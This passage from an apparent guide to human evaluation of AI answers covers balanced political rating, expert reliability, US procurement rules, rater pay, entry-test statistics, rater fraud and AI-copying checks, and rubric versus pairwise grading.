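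People on the more conservative side of an issue gave the balanced answers an average rating of 0.68, and those on the more liberal side gave them 0.69. For GPT-5.4's ordinary answers, the averages were 0.60 and 0.72, respectively. The ratings used a five-point scale on which "agree" counts as 0.75, so an average of 0.68 is slightly below "agree" and does not mean that 68% of people approved. The balanced answer best met the definition on 60% of the issues, and no other type did so on more than 15%.

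Approval fell by less than 10%, on average, when people saw a balanced answer instead of one that argued for their side. When they were asked whether the answer was fair, the drop was 2% or less, so they found an answer that argued only for their own side about as fair as one that presented both. Raters from only one side would therefore be poor at telling the two kinds of answer apart, which is a strong practical reason to recruit from both sides.

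Party membership is an imperfect way to identify the sides of an issue. In the same data, people's positions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with whether they were generally liberal or conservative, so a developer should ask raters where they stand on the issue itself.

#### When equal approval rewards a false statement

Both groups can prefer a false answer to an accurate one. Supporters of the cap may dislike reading that permits fell further in the city than in neighbouring towns, and opponents may dislike reading that permits fell in those towns at all. Suppose someone adds a fifth answer, identical to the balanced one except that it falsely says nobody has published any figures on permits. If supporters give it 0.71 and opponents 0.70, it beats the accurate answer with both groups. The accurate answer then drops off the frontier, and the rule selects the false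 one.

Stray and colleagues expect this to be uncommon, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which pushes answers toward the facts. They leave the question to future research, and their experiment can't answer it because they chose issues that depend on values. Their argument is plausible when a false statement hurts one side and that side knows it is false. But neither side has reason to object to a falsehood that suits both, or to one that neither can recognise. A developer can reduce the problem by having people who know the facts remove inaccurate answers before the two sides rate them.

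Some people also object to balance itself. On abortion, conservatives gave the balanced answer 26% less approval than the answer that took their side. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Others argue that treating a powerful group and a weak one equally only preserves the existing imbalance. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, and that the sides often dispute which of them has more power. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be right.

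Someone also has to decide which positions count as sides. One suggested method is to summarise public opinion as k positions and guarantee representation to any cohesive group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With four positions, a group needs 25% of the population to be guaranteed representation. A group with 5% would need there to be twenty positions. Because the rule is based on the size of groups and not the quality of their arguments, it includes popular but mistaken views and may exclude well-founded minority ones.

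### Subject experts

Experts are the obvious choice for catching the false statement about permits, but their judgment is more reliable on some tasks than others. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) argues that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment contains stable patterns and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with clear feedback. It also warns that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

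In *Competence in Experts*, Shanteau (1992) reached a similar view by comparing professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters tended to perform well, while clinical psychologists and stockbrokers tended to perform poorly. Experts did better when tasks were repetitive, when feedback was available, and when they judged physical things rather than human behaviour.

Political forecasting meets these conditions poorly. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did little or no better than chance and worse than simple extrapolations from past trends. Well-informed people forecasting outside their speciality did about as well as the specialists. Experts who combined many ideas were more accurate than those who relied on one big theory.

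Tetlock tested experts' predictions, so his results don't show that experts are bad at checking existing facts. A housing economist can look up how far permits fell and explain why the neighbouring towns make a useful comparison. The same economist deserves much less trust on whether keeping the cap will raise rents in ten years. An answer that states such a forecast as settled should lose marks for overconfidence, even if most of the panel agrees with it.

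Experts can also share a political lean. In *Faculty Voter Registration in Economics, History, Journalism, Law, and Psychology*, Langbert, Quain and Klein (2016) checked the voter registration of 7,243 professors at 40 leading US universities. They found 11.5 registered Democrats for every registered Republican, with ratios of 4.5 to 1 in economics and 33.5 to 1 in history. A panel recruited from such departments without regard to politics might share a blind spot about what an answer should emphasise, although these figures don't show that the professors get facts wrong.

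A developer can limit this by recruiting experts with different politics, asking them narrow questions and requiring a source for each correction. If left-leaning and right-leaning economists give the same permit figures, their politics probably didn't affect the result. If they split along political lines, the developer should check whether the question was factual. But giving each party half the seats doesn't make the panel accurate. Forum AI evaluates models with expert panels, and its *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* warns against confusing partisanship with truth.

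### Separating facts, fair description and values

The rent-cap question combines several kinds of question, so no single pool of raters suits all of it. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each one. For political answers, it helps to separate facts, fair description and values.

How far permits fell is a question of fact, so experts with access to the figures should answer it, regardless of public opinion or whether both sides approve equally of the answer. The experts should also list the important facts an answer ought to include, since people on either side may approve of an answer without knowing what it leaves out.

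People who hold each view should judge whether the answer describes their side's case fairly. A tenant who supports the cap can say whether the answer gives supporters' real reasons, and a landlord who opposes it can do the same for opponents. An expert may know both arguments well and still present one in a form that its supporters wouldn't recognise. Stray's original question, whether an answer fairly includes the rater's perspective, fits this purpose better than a general question about approval.

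Whether protecting existing tenants is worth having fewer new flats is a value judgment. Economists can estimate how many fewer flats would be built, but their training gives them no special right to decide whether the city should accept that loss. The AI developer has to decide whether the assistant should take a position at all. The developer can make that decision itself and publish the policy, or agree in advance to follow a representative group's decision.

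These categories overlap. Whether the cap "has worked" depends on whether its purpose was to limit rents for existing tenants or to make housing easier to find. A good answer can report the results for both goals without choosing between them. Experts can then check each result, and people on both sides can say whether the goal they care about got fair treatment.

### What US federal rules ask of suppliers

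Companies that sell language models to the US government also have to consider its definition of neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the models that agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* means it should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate answers to favour "ideological dogmas". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

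The order's example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Many supporters of DEI programmes would reject that description, so the order's wording would probably do badly in a test of equal approval.

Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the principles in December 2025. Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request four things from every supplier:

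- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or training data
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Agencies can also ask for information such as system prompts, content filters, and the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests. The memo's example of such a test is a pair of prompts on a political topic. Contracts must allow the agency to end them if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible.

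The memo leaves each agency to decide whether a model complies but sets no standard for whose judgment to use. Suppliers run their own bias tests, so they choose the raters or automated graders. In *Lawfare*, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for allowing this self-evaluation.

Agencies have since applied the principles in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, published a draft contract clause in March 2026 and a revised one in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped an explicit reference to DEI but kept the principles. It also made suppliers liable for the cost of removing a model only if they had received written notice of a violation and failed to fix it.

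The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to follow. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops most of the language about unbiased AI principles, including the ban on partisan judgments. Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly increases bias. The government keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time.

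In Will's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomes the change and calls the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says the shorter clause leaves less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a supplier.

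The original principles remain in force elsewhere. On 20 October 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates based on those principles and said compliance was mandatory. Two agencies could therefore judge the same supplier's evidence of neutrality against different wording. The supplier could test with a balanced pool of raters and explain that method to both agencies, but neither has agreed to accept the raters' judgments.

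## Recruiting specialized raters and verifying them

For an answer about the rent cap, a developer may want a housing economist to check the permit figures, and people on both sides of the issue to judge how fairly the answer describes their case. The developer must then find these people and confirm that they know what they claim to. Suppliers advertise large numbers of experts, but the evidence of their expertise can be anything from a supervised test to an unchecked line in an online profile.

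### Stating what the rater must know

The job requirement for the eviction question works better if it describes the task instead of asking for a lawyer. Within ten minutes, the rater must be able to find the current deadline for appealing against an eviction order in this jurisdiction and say when a court may extend it. A contract lawyer may never have handled an eviction, and a housing lawyer from another country will know a different deadline. A tenancy adviser with no law degree might already know the right one.

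The developer can turn such a description into test items. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), which evaluates AI-made videos about research papers, screened raters this way for 20 papers. Before judging videos about a paper, raters had to correctly answer 7 of 10 background questions about it. A language model helped produce the reference answers, which developers should avoid when the raters' job is to catch a language model's mistakes.

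### Where to find raters

A company's own staff know its policies and don't need identity checks. They suit a company that wants raters to apply the company's judgment, but they are few and have an interest in the product looking good. Universities can supply students and researchers whose enrolment is easy to confirm. Professional bodies, such as bar associations and medical councils, keep registers of who is qualified to practise, though recruiting through them is usually slower.

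Large AI companies also hire through contractor marketplaces, which recruit specialists for rating projects. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, names Mercor and Handshake AI among them. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour and condensed matter physicists $170. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the crowd-work site. Journalists are another possible source of raters for political work. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how Outlier, a marketplace owned by Scale AI, recruited them.

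The $400 rate is far from typical. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a job board's summary of 3,262 advertised rates, puts the median at $50 an hour in early December 2026. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares what different suppliers advertise for the same field:

| Field | Highest supplier median, per hour | Lowest supplier median, per hour |
|---|---|---|
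| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps exist because suppliers hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the medians for law, medicine and finance together ranged from $24 to $300. These are advertised rates, which may differ from what raters earn and from what the developer pays the supplier. At $141 an hour, a lawyer who spends ten minutes on a comparison costs $23.50, before the supplier's fee. The adverts don't show whether expensive lawyers catch more errors than cheap ones, so a developer should give the same test to a few raters from each supplier before signing a large contract.

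Mercor uses AI to interview applicants. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Mercor had helped evaluate more than 468,000 applicants by February 2025. It had only about 50 employees and contractors when its annual revenue reached $50 million, far too few for staff to interview so many people. Automated interviews can give every applicant the same questions and include follow-ups to vague answers. But applicants score well mainly by giving good explanations, which they can get from another AI model. Before relying on the interviews, a developer should ask the supplier how well interview scores predict raters' accuracy on answers with gold labels.

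### Checking identity and credentials

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes qualification filters from qualification tests. A filter selects people by a recorded attribute, such as native language, location or past approval rate, while a test requires them to perform a task. A degree requirement is a filter, so its reliability depends on the accuracy of the record.

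Those records can be very poor. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises an *Inc.* magazine investigation of a Scale AI programme that was supposed to supply Google with experts. A former manager said clients required certain degrees but that there were "no verification checks". Internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before work reached customers.

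Even when someone passes a sign-up check honestly, the check shows only who opened the account. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as the owner of an Outlier account and offered 40% of its earnings to anyone who would do the work. All six of the interested people they spoke to in Kenya said they could get around the location checks with residential proxies, which make a connection appear to come from a home in another country. One showed the reporters a Canadian account he had used the week before.

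Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to such accounts, as quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. The number of adverts overstates the trade, because some sellers are scammers. One took $100 from the AlgorithmWatch reporters and never handed over an account. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it monitors accounts for suspicious behaviour. One broker complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

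Someone working through a rented account may be competent (one of the six specialised in mathematics), but the developer has checked somebody else's credentials. A rater hired for knowledge of Canada may never have been there. A developer can reduce the risk by looking up licences in the official register, matching the name to an identity document on a live video call, and repeating the call at random times during the work. The case for these precautions rests on known failures rather than experiments showing that they improve ratings.

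### The arithmetic of an entry test

An entry test asks applicants to judge real answers for which the developer already has gold labels. Suppose it has 20 items and a pass mark of 16. If an applicant judges each item correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items are right. An applicant who is right 60% of the time passes about 5% of the time, and one who is right 85% of the time passes about 83% of the time.

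The quality of the people who pass also depends on who applies. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are strong (right 85% of the time) and 800 are weak (right 60% of the time), about 166 strong and 41 weak applicants pass, so 80% of those who pass are strong. If only 50 of the 1,000 are strong, about 41 of them pass along with 48 weak ones, and most of the new "experts" are weak. The table shows how the length of the test changes this, with the pass mark kept at 80%:

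| Items and pass mark | Weak applicants who pass | Strong applicants who pass | Strong share of passers, if 1 in 5 applicants is strong | The same, if 1 in 20 is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 8 right | 17% | 82% | 55% | 21% |
| 20 items, 16 right | 5% | 83% | 80% | 46% |
| 40 items, 32 right | 0.6% | 86% | 97% | 88% |

A longer test is most valuable when strong applicants are rare, as they often are when a well-paid job is advertised to everyone. Lowering the pass mark removes much of the benefit. With 10 items and a pass mark of 7, 38% of weak applicants would pass.

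Retakes also weaken the test. If everyone can try three different versions, a weak applicant's chance of passing at least once rises to about 15%. When one applicant in five is strong, the share of passers who are strong falls from 80% to 63%. People who open several accounts get the same advantage.

A good overall score can also hide weak specialist knowledge. For example, a 20-item test with a pass mark of 16 might contain 16 faults that any careful reader would notice and four that require specialist knowledge. An applicant with a 95% chance of judging each easy item correctly but only a 30% chance on each specialist item would still pass 78% of the time. The specialist items need their own pass mark, and there must be more than four of them. Items that every applicant gets right can be removed, since they don't help distinguish between applicants.

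Copying from AI is harder to deal with. An applicant who copies answers from a model that is right 90% of the time passes about 96% of the time, more often than strong applicants do. In a pool where 10% of applicants copy, 20% are strong and 70% are weak, only 56% of those who pass are strong, and nearly a third are copying. Supervising the test reduces the problem, and so does choosing items that current models get wrong, which are also the items where a human rater adds most.

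#### Paying for the test and checking that it works

*QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, used a paid entry test. Crowd workers read a passage of about 3,000 words and answered ten questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, they had to get nearly all the clear questions right, spot at least one of the ambiguous ones, and recognise at least half of the clear ones as clear. Of the 148 people who took the test, 45 passed. Everyone received $5, and those who passed received another $5, so each successful recruit cost about $21 in test payments. Ambiguous questions are also worth including in tests for expert raters, who should be able to recognise when a question has no single answer.

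Many suppliers don't pay applicants to take qualification tests. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that 53% said they received no pay for taking these tests. The survey recruited through social media and workers' networks, so its percentages may not represent the whole industry. Still, a busy specialist has little reason to take a long unpaid test with no guarantee of work, so unpaid testing could lower the share of strong applicants.

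Entry tests are common, but little direct evidence shows how much they improve ratings. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) posted the same image-rating task with different entry requirements on the same day. Adding a location filter and a three-question skill test raised agreement between raters, who also spent longer on the task. Higher agreement does not show that their ratings were more accurate, and basic skill at comparing pictures is very different from knowledge of housing law.

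A developer can measure the benefit of the test by giving the same paid trial work to applicants who passed and a few who narrowly failed, then comparing how well both groups rate new answers that have gold labels. If both groups do equally well, the test is choosing people for something the job doesn't need. This comparison checks individual applicants, whereas the planted-fault test described earlier shows whether the resulting pool can detect a particular fault.

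### Checking raters during the work

A rater who passes an entry test can later get tired, start guessing or hand the account to someone else. To catch this, developers commonly hide gold items, whose correct labels are already known, among the ordinary ones. For *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), a dataset of news headlines labelled for emotion, the researchers made test questions by changing words in unambiguous headlines so that the correct label changed too. The test questions equalled about 10% of the data, and raters had to get 95% of them right.

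Clear-cut items like these catch careless raters. A rater who picks at random between two answers has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more of 20 hidden items right. To check specialist knowledge, some hidden items should contain the faults that the developer hired experts to find. The researchers also looked for unreliable raters by checking how often each agreed with the majority. When most raters share a blind spot, that check would flag the one rater who knew the right eviction deadline.

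Other projects have a reviewer inspect finished work. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which tests AI-generated video, researchers inspected a random 20% of each batch of labels. If more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, a different rater redid the whole batch. If 15 labels in a batch of 100 are wrong, a reviewer who inspects 20 will find the three or more errors needed to trigger the rule only about 60% of the time. Inspection works better when the developer adds up each rater's errors across batches, but it still depends on a reviewer who knows the subject. One business specialist in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of workers described being marked down by a reviewer who didn't specialize in business.

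### Raters who use AI to write their ratings

When a rater copies an AI model's verdict, the developer pays for a human judgment and gets another automated one. If that model has the same faults as the model being tested, the copied rating will miss them too.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI contractors had been dismissed for using AI. Two of the three contractors interviewed about OpenAI's projects said this had happened, and one said it happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, which said that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one. The interviews show that dismissals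 happened, but not how common AI use is.

According to an internal document, people who reviewed other contractors' work were not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools "are not reliable". Instead, they were to judge the overall pattern of signs of AI use, including repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They were not to tell raters what had made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

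The advice about detectors is sound. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written comments and 5% of human ones, and 10% of comments are AI-written. Of 1,000 comments, it will flag 90 AI-written and 45 human ones, so a third of the flags are wrong. But a reviewer's impression may be no more accurate. Keeping the reasons secret also makes it harder for an innocent rater to appeal.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI-generated ones. The most common warning signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. Only five had used automated detectors. Many had warned workers not to use AI, added attention checks or disabled copying and pasting, but the survey didn't test whether these measures worked. The paper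 cites an earlier estimate that 30% to 40% of crowd workers used AI on writing tasks. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

A preference judgment may be just a click, which leaves no writing style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical check for this case. The developer first has an AI model label the same items. It then takes pairs of items that the model labelled identically, and calculates for each rater

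score = agreement with another rater on the same item − agreement with that rater's label on a different item

Suppose the model preferred answer A in every pair being examined, and A is better in 80% of them. Two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on the same pair with probability 0.68. If their labels come from different pairs, they match with probability 0.56. An honest rater's average score is the difference, about 0.12. A rater who copies the model always chooses A, and so matches the other rater equally often whether their labels come from the same pair or different ones. The copier's score therefore averages zero.

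The method needs no gold labels, and it worked well in simulations that combined real labelling data with simulated cheaters. It can fail if raters copy from a model that behaves differently from the developer's, or if they work out their own answer and then blend it with the AI's. It also raises raters' scores for anything they have in common beyond the AI's labels, which could include a shared blind spot. A low score therefore justifies retesting a rater under supervision but not dismissing them.

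### Tasks outside a rater's knowledge

Careful recruitment is wasted if experts then receive tasks outside their field. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that rated answers from Google's Gemini. Contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they reportedly "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", but should rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip prompts that were largely incomplete, or harmful ones that required special consent.

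Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that accuracy need not suffer, because raters were supposed to judge only what they understood.

This defence holds if the rating form separates accuracy from style and lets the rater mark accuracy as "not checked". A non-lawyer can then say that an eviction answer is clear without vouching for the deadline it gives. If the form has only an overall score, or nobody reads the note, the clear but wrong answer gets a good rating. Even if the company uses ratings only for measurement, it may believe that a faulty model is accurate.

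Raters have described being told to judge accuracy in subjects they don't know. For the Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, Bansal (2025) interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One, from a better-paid group called "super raters", had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics for accuracy without knowing either subject. Another said the time allowed per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, although she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words.

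In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 46% of respondents said that at least several times a week they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than half of those with expected completion times said the times were often too short for accurate work. One rater explained that a task estimated at five minutes paid for only five, even if it took ten. A rater who takes twice the expected time to look up a deadline therefore earns half the hourly wage.

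A biologist with a PhD said in the same survey that the employer had recruited experts and then given nearly everyone the same work. To avoid this, a developer should record which subject tests each rater has passed, assign tasks accordingly, and let raters return a task without losing pay. It should also time a few experts who are checking answers properly before setting a time limit. Frequent returns in one subject show where the developer needs to recruit.

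### Recruiting for political work

Raters of political content must meet requirements that a subject test can't check. A housing economist may know the permit figures well and also advise the landlords' association. The developer should ask applicants about their position on the issue, any paid or voluntary work for parties, campaigns or lobby groups, and any financial stake in the outcome.

How to use this information depends on the rater's role. An adviser to the landlords' association shouldn't settle whether the permit figures are correct, at least not alone. The adviser could help judge whether an answer describes the landlords' case fairly, but ordinary opponents of the cap are a better choice because nobody pays them to win the argument. Excluding everyone with a stake would go too far, because most residents either rent or own a home, and a panel without them would represent nobody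 affected by the policy.

Disclosure depends on honesty, and if a recruiter advertises for opponents of the cap, some supporters may claim to be opponents to get the work. It is safer to ask for people's views in a general questionnaire before telling them which views are needed, and to repeat the question later. These precautions come from survey work, and their effect on the quality of AI ratings is unproven.

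#### Keeping the sides balanced

Equal numbers of applicants may not produce equal numbers of raters. Suppose half the cap's supporters pass the entry test but only 30% of its opponents do. The developer should first remove any items whose gold labels depend on opinion. If the remaining items are sound and the gap persists, the developer should keep the same pass mark for everyone and can test more opponents. At the same pass rates, testing 100 opponents and 60 supporters would yield about 30 raters on each side.

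Even when the pool of raters is balanced, the group rating a particular answer may not be. If the developer draws four raters at random from a large, evenly divided pool, the group will have two raters from each side only 37.5% of the time, and all four will be from the same side 12.5% of the time. The developer can avoid this by assigning two raters from each side to every answer. The recruiter also has to hire enough people on each side that a few very active raters don't supply most of that side's verdicts.

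Recruiting raters from both sides has better support than disclosure does. The equal-approval experiment described earlier gives a reason to do it, but that experiment measured how ordinary people judged answers and did not test whether balanced recruitment produces a better model.

#### Local knowledge and conflicts of interest

People can rent accounts that appear to be in Canada or Italy, so a local address is weak evidence of local knowledge. A short test is more informative. Applicants could explain what a "right-to-work law" does, or what someone may signal by writing "Derry" instead of "Londonderry". They should answer live, because otherwise they could get the answers from a language model. The developer should change the phrases often and ask local people to suggest new ones.

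Some raters may have a motive to give wrong answers. A contractor who had trained models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training. An entry test can't detect this, because a rater who can identify the worst response can also pass the test. Hidden gold items can detect it, but they could miss a partisan who rates everything honestly except answers about one politician. Some of the hidden items should therefore be political, with gold labels that depend on checkable facts.

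Suppliers can have conflicts of interest too. Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale AI days after Meta, a competitor, invested billions of dollars in Scale AI and hired its founder. A supplier may see a developer's prompts and rating instructions, and the faults that raters find in its models. The developer should therefore ask who owns the supplier and which political clients it serves, and require notice if either changes.

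#### Protecting raters' privacy

A list of raters' names and political views could expose them to harassment or the loss of other work. European Union law gives data about political opinions special protection. The developer rarely needs the names, so the supplier can check identities and give each rater a code. The developer can then store political views under the code alone and delete them when the project ends. Published results should avoid describing small groups, since a phrase like "the two conservative housing lawyers in the panel" may be enough to identify the raters.

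Confidentiality also has to protect users. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarised what the user wanted, and rated several possible replies. The contractors didn't see usernames, but they sometimes saw a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, including where they might live. OpenAI said it filters out personal information first but acknowledged that some gets through. A rater who also works for a political campaign could therefore read a voter's private questions about the election, which is a strong reason to ask raters about such work before granting them access.

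## Collecting, weighting and combining the ratings

After hiring and testing raters, a developer has to decide what to ask them and how to combine their verdicts into one label. Either decision can hide a fault that a rater noticed. For example, an expert's objection to a wrong eviction deadline is lost if raters can give only an overall score, or if five crowd raters outvote the expert.

### Choosing between two answers or scoring each one

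Raters can pick the better of two answers, or they can score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by having 51 practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, judge AI-written work on 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or redrafting a contract clause. The researchers had instructed a model to write at three levels of quality, so they knew which answers were meant to be better. On any one task, each lawyer used only one method.

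| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Correlation with the intended order, with all judgments on a task pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that favoured the higher level (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the lawyers recovered the intended order exactly on every task. The difference between the methods is much larger for pooled judgments than for individual ones because pooling strengthens a modest tendency. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each were right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 would be right 93% of the time. Rubric scores gained less from pooling. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics often failed to separate the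 levels, and adding raters doesn't help when a rubric omits what makes one answer better than another.

Length accounts for much of the lawyers' success with pairs. The better piece was the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the weaker piece in some pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such comparisons. The share who chose the excellent piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a piece as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent piece 57% of the time at equal length, and about two thirds of their original advantage over chance was associated with length. Favouring longer legal work isn't necessarily bias, since it can cover more and may really be better. But 0.908 is a poor guide to how well lawyers recognise quality apart from length.

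The quality levels also differed in depth, precision, completeness, clarity, nuance and willingness to take a position. None contained a planted legal error, so the experiment didn't test which method is better at catching a wrong deadline. Pairwise choice can miss such an error because, if both answers give the wrong deadline, the rater still picks one and the label doesn't record the error.

The main argument for rubrics is that people can check the resulting grade. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and language models grade legal answers, argues that rubrics should be the default when someone may need to examine or contest a grade. A preference alone gives no reasons and ranks an answer only against the one it was compared with. Nagl also objects that the levels in *JudgmentBench* raised or lowered every quality of an answer together, whereas real answers differ in which issues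 they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences.

Some direct evidence suggests that rubrics make graders more consistent. In one mock exam that Nagl reviews, graders' marks for the same work had a spread of 5.25 points without a scoring scheme and 2.94 points with one, on the 0-to-18 scale used in German law exams. In another study, pairs of lawyers answering yes-or-no questions about the quality of legal research agreed with a kappa of 0.64.

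An answer with a fatal error can still score high on a rubric. In a Polish study, an automated grader that had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. One suggested precaution is to list in advance the errors that fail an answer regardless of its other merits. On the eviction question, the list should include a wrong deadline, which might otherwise lose the answer only one point in ten. Nobody has tested whether such a list would have changed the three scores in the Polish study.

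A developer can use both methods on the same answers. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters scored two answers on several qualities, including correctness, and also said which they preferred and why. A reward model that combined the two kinds of training scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. This was the best result as of October 2024. For specialist answers, a sensible form would begin with a few yes-or-no questions about specific faults, each with a "not checked" option, and end with the overall preference. The questions have to come first because an overall impression can influence how a rater judges individual criteria, which psychologists call a halo effect.

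### Order, blinding and reasons

The software should randomise which answer appears first and record the order. The developer can then measure how often position changes the verdict, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for model evaluations. The software should also randomise the sequence of tasks, so that the same items don't always come last, when raters are tired.

Raters should not see the model's name or anyone else's rating. Nagl cites evidence that graders drift toward a grade they have already seen, so a second expert who reviews the first one's label is not an independent check. Two experts should judge separately, and a third should settle their disagreements. Hidden gold items can also show whether a rater is becoming stricter or more lenient over time. High-stakes exams use scripts with known scores for the same purpose.

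Written reasons are most useful when someone else can verify them, because raters can fluently defend even an answer they rejected. If an expert marks the sentence with the wrong deadline and cites the statute, a reviewer can check the deadline against it. But Nagl warns that a quoted passage shows where the grader looked and doesn't prove the grader judged it correctly. Reasons also take time to write, so a developer might require them only for factual objections and for items experts disagree on.

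The developer should store every rater's label separately, along with the rater's code, the subject, the time taken and the version of the rubric. If only the majority label is kept, no one can later find out that the one dissenter was the only housing lawyer in the group. If the rubric turns out to be flawed, the developer should correct it in a new version and have raters re-grade every affected answer.

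### How much an expert's vote should count

Suppose raters choose between answers A and B, and nothing favours either answer beforehand. A rater who is right with probability p chooses A with probability p if A is better, and with probability 1 − p if B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. If raters err independently, the developer can multiply the effects of all their votes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

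log-odds that A is better = Σ wᵢ over raters who chose A − Σ wᵢ over raters who chose B

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

| Chance that the rater is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.85 | 1.73 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 |

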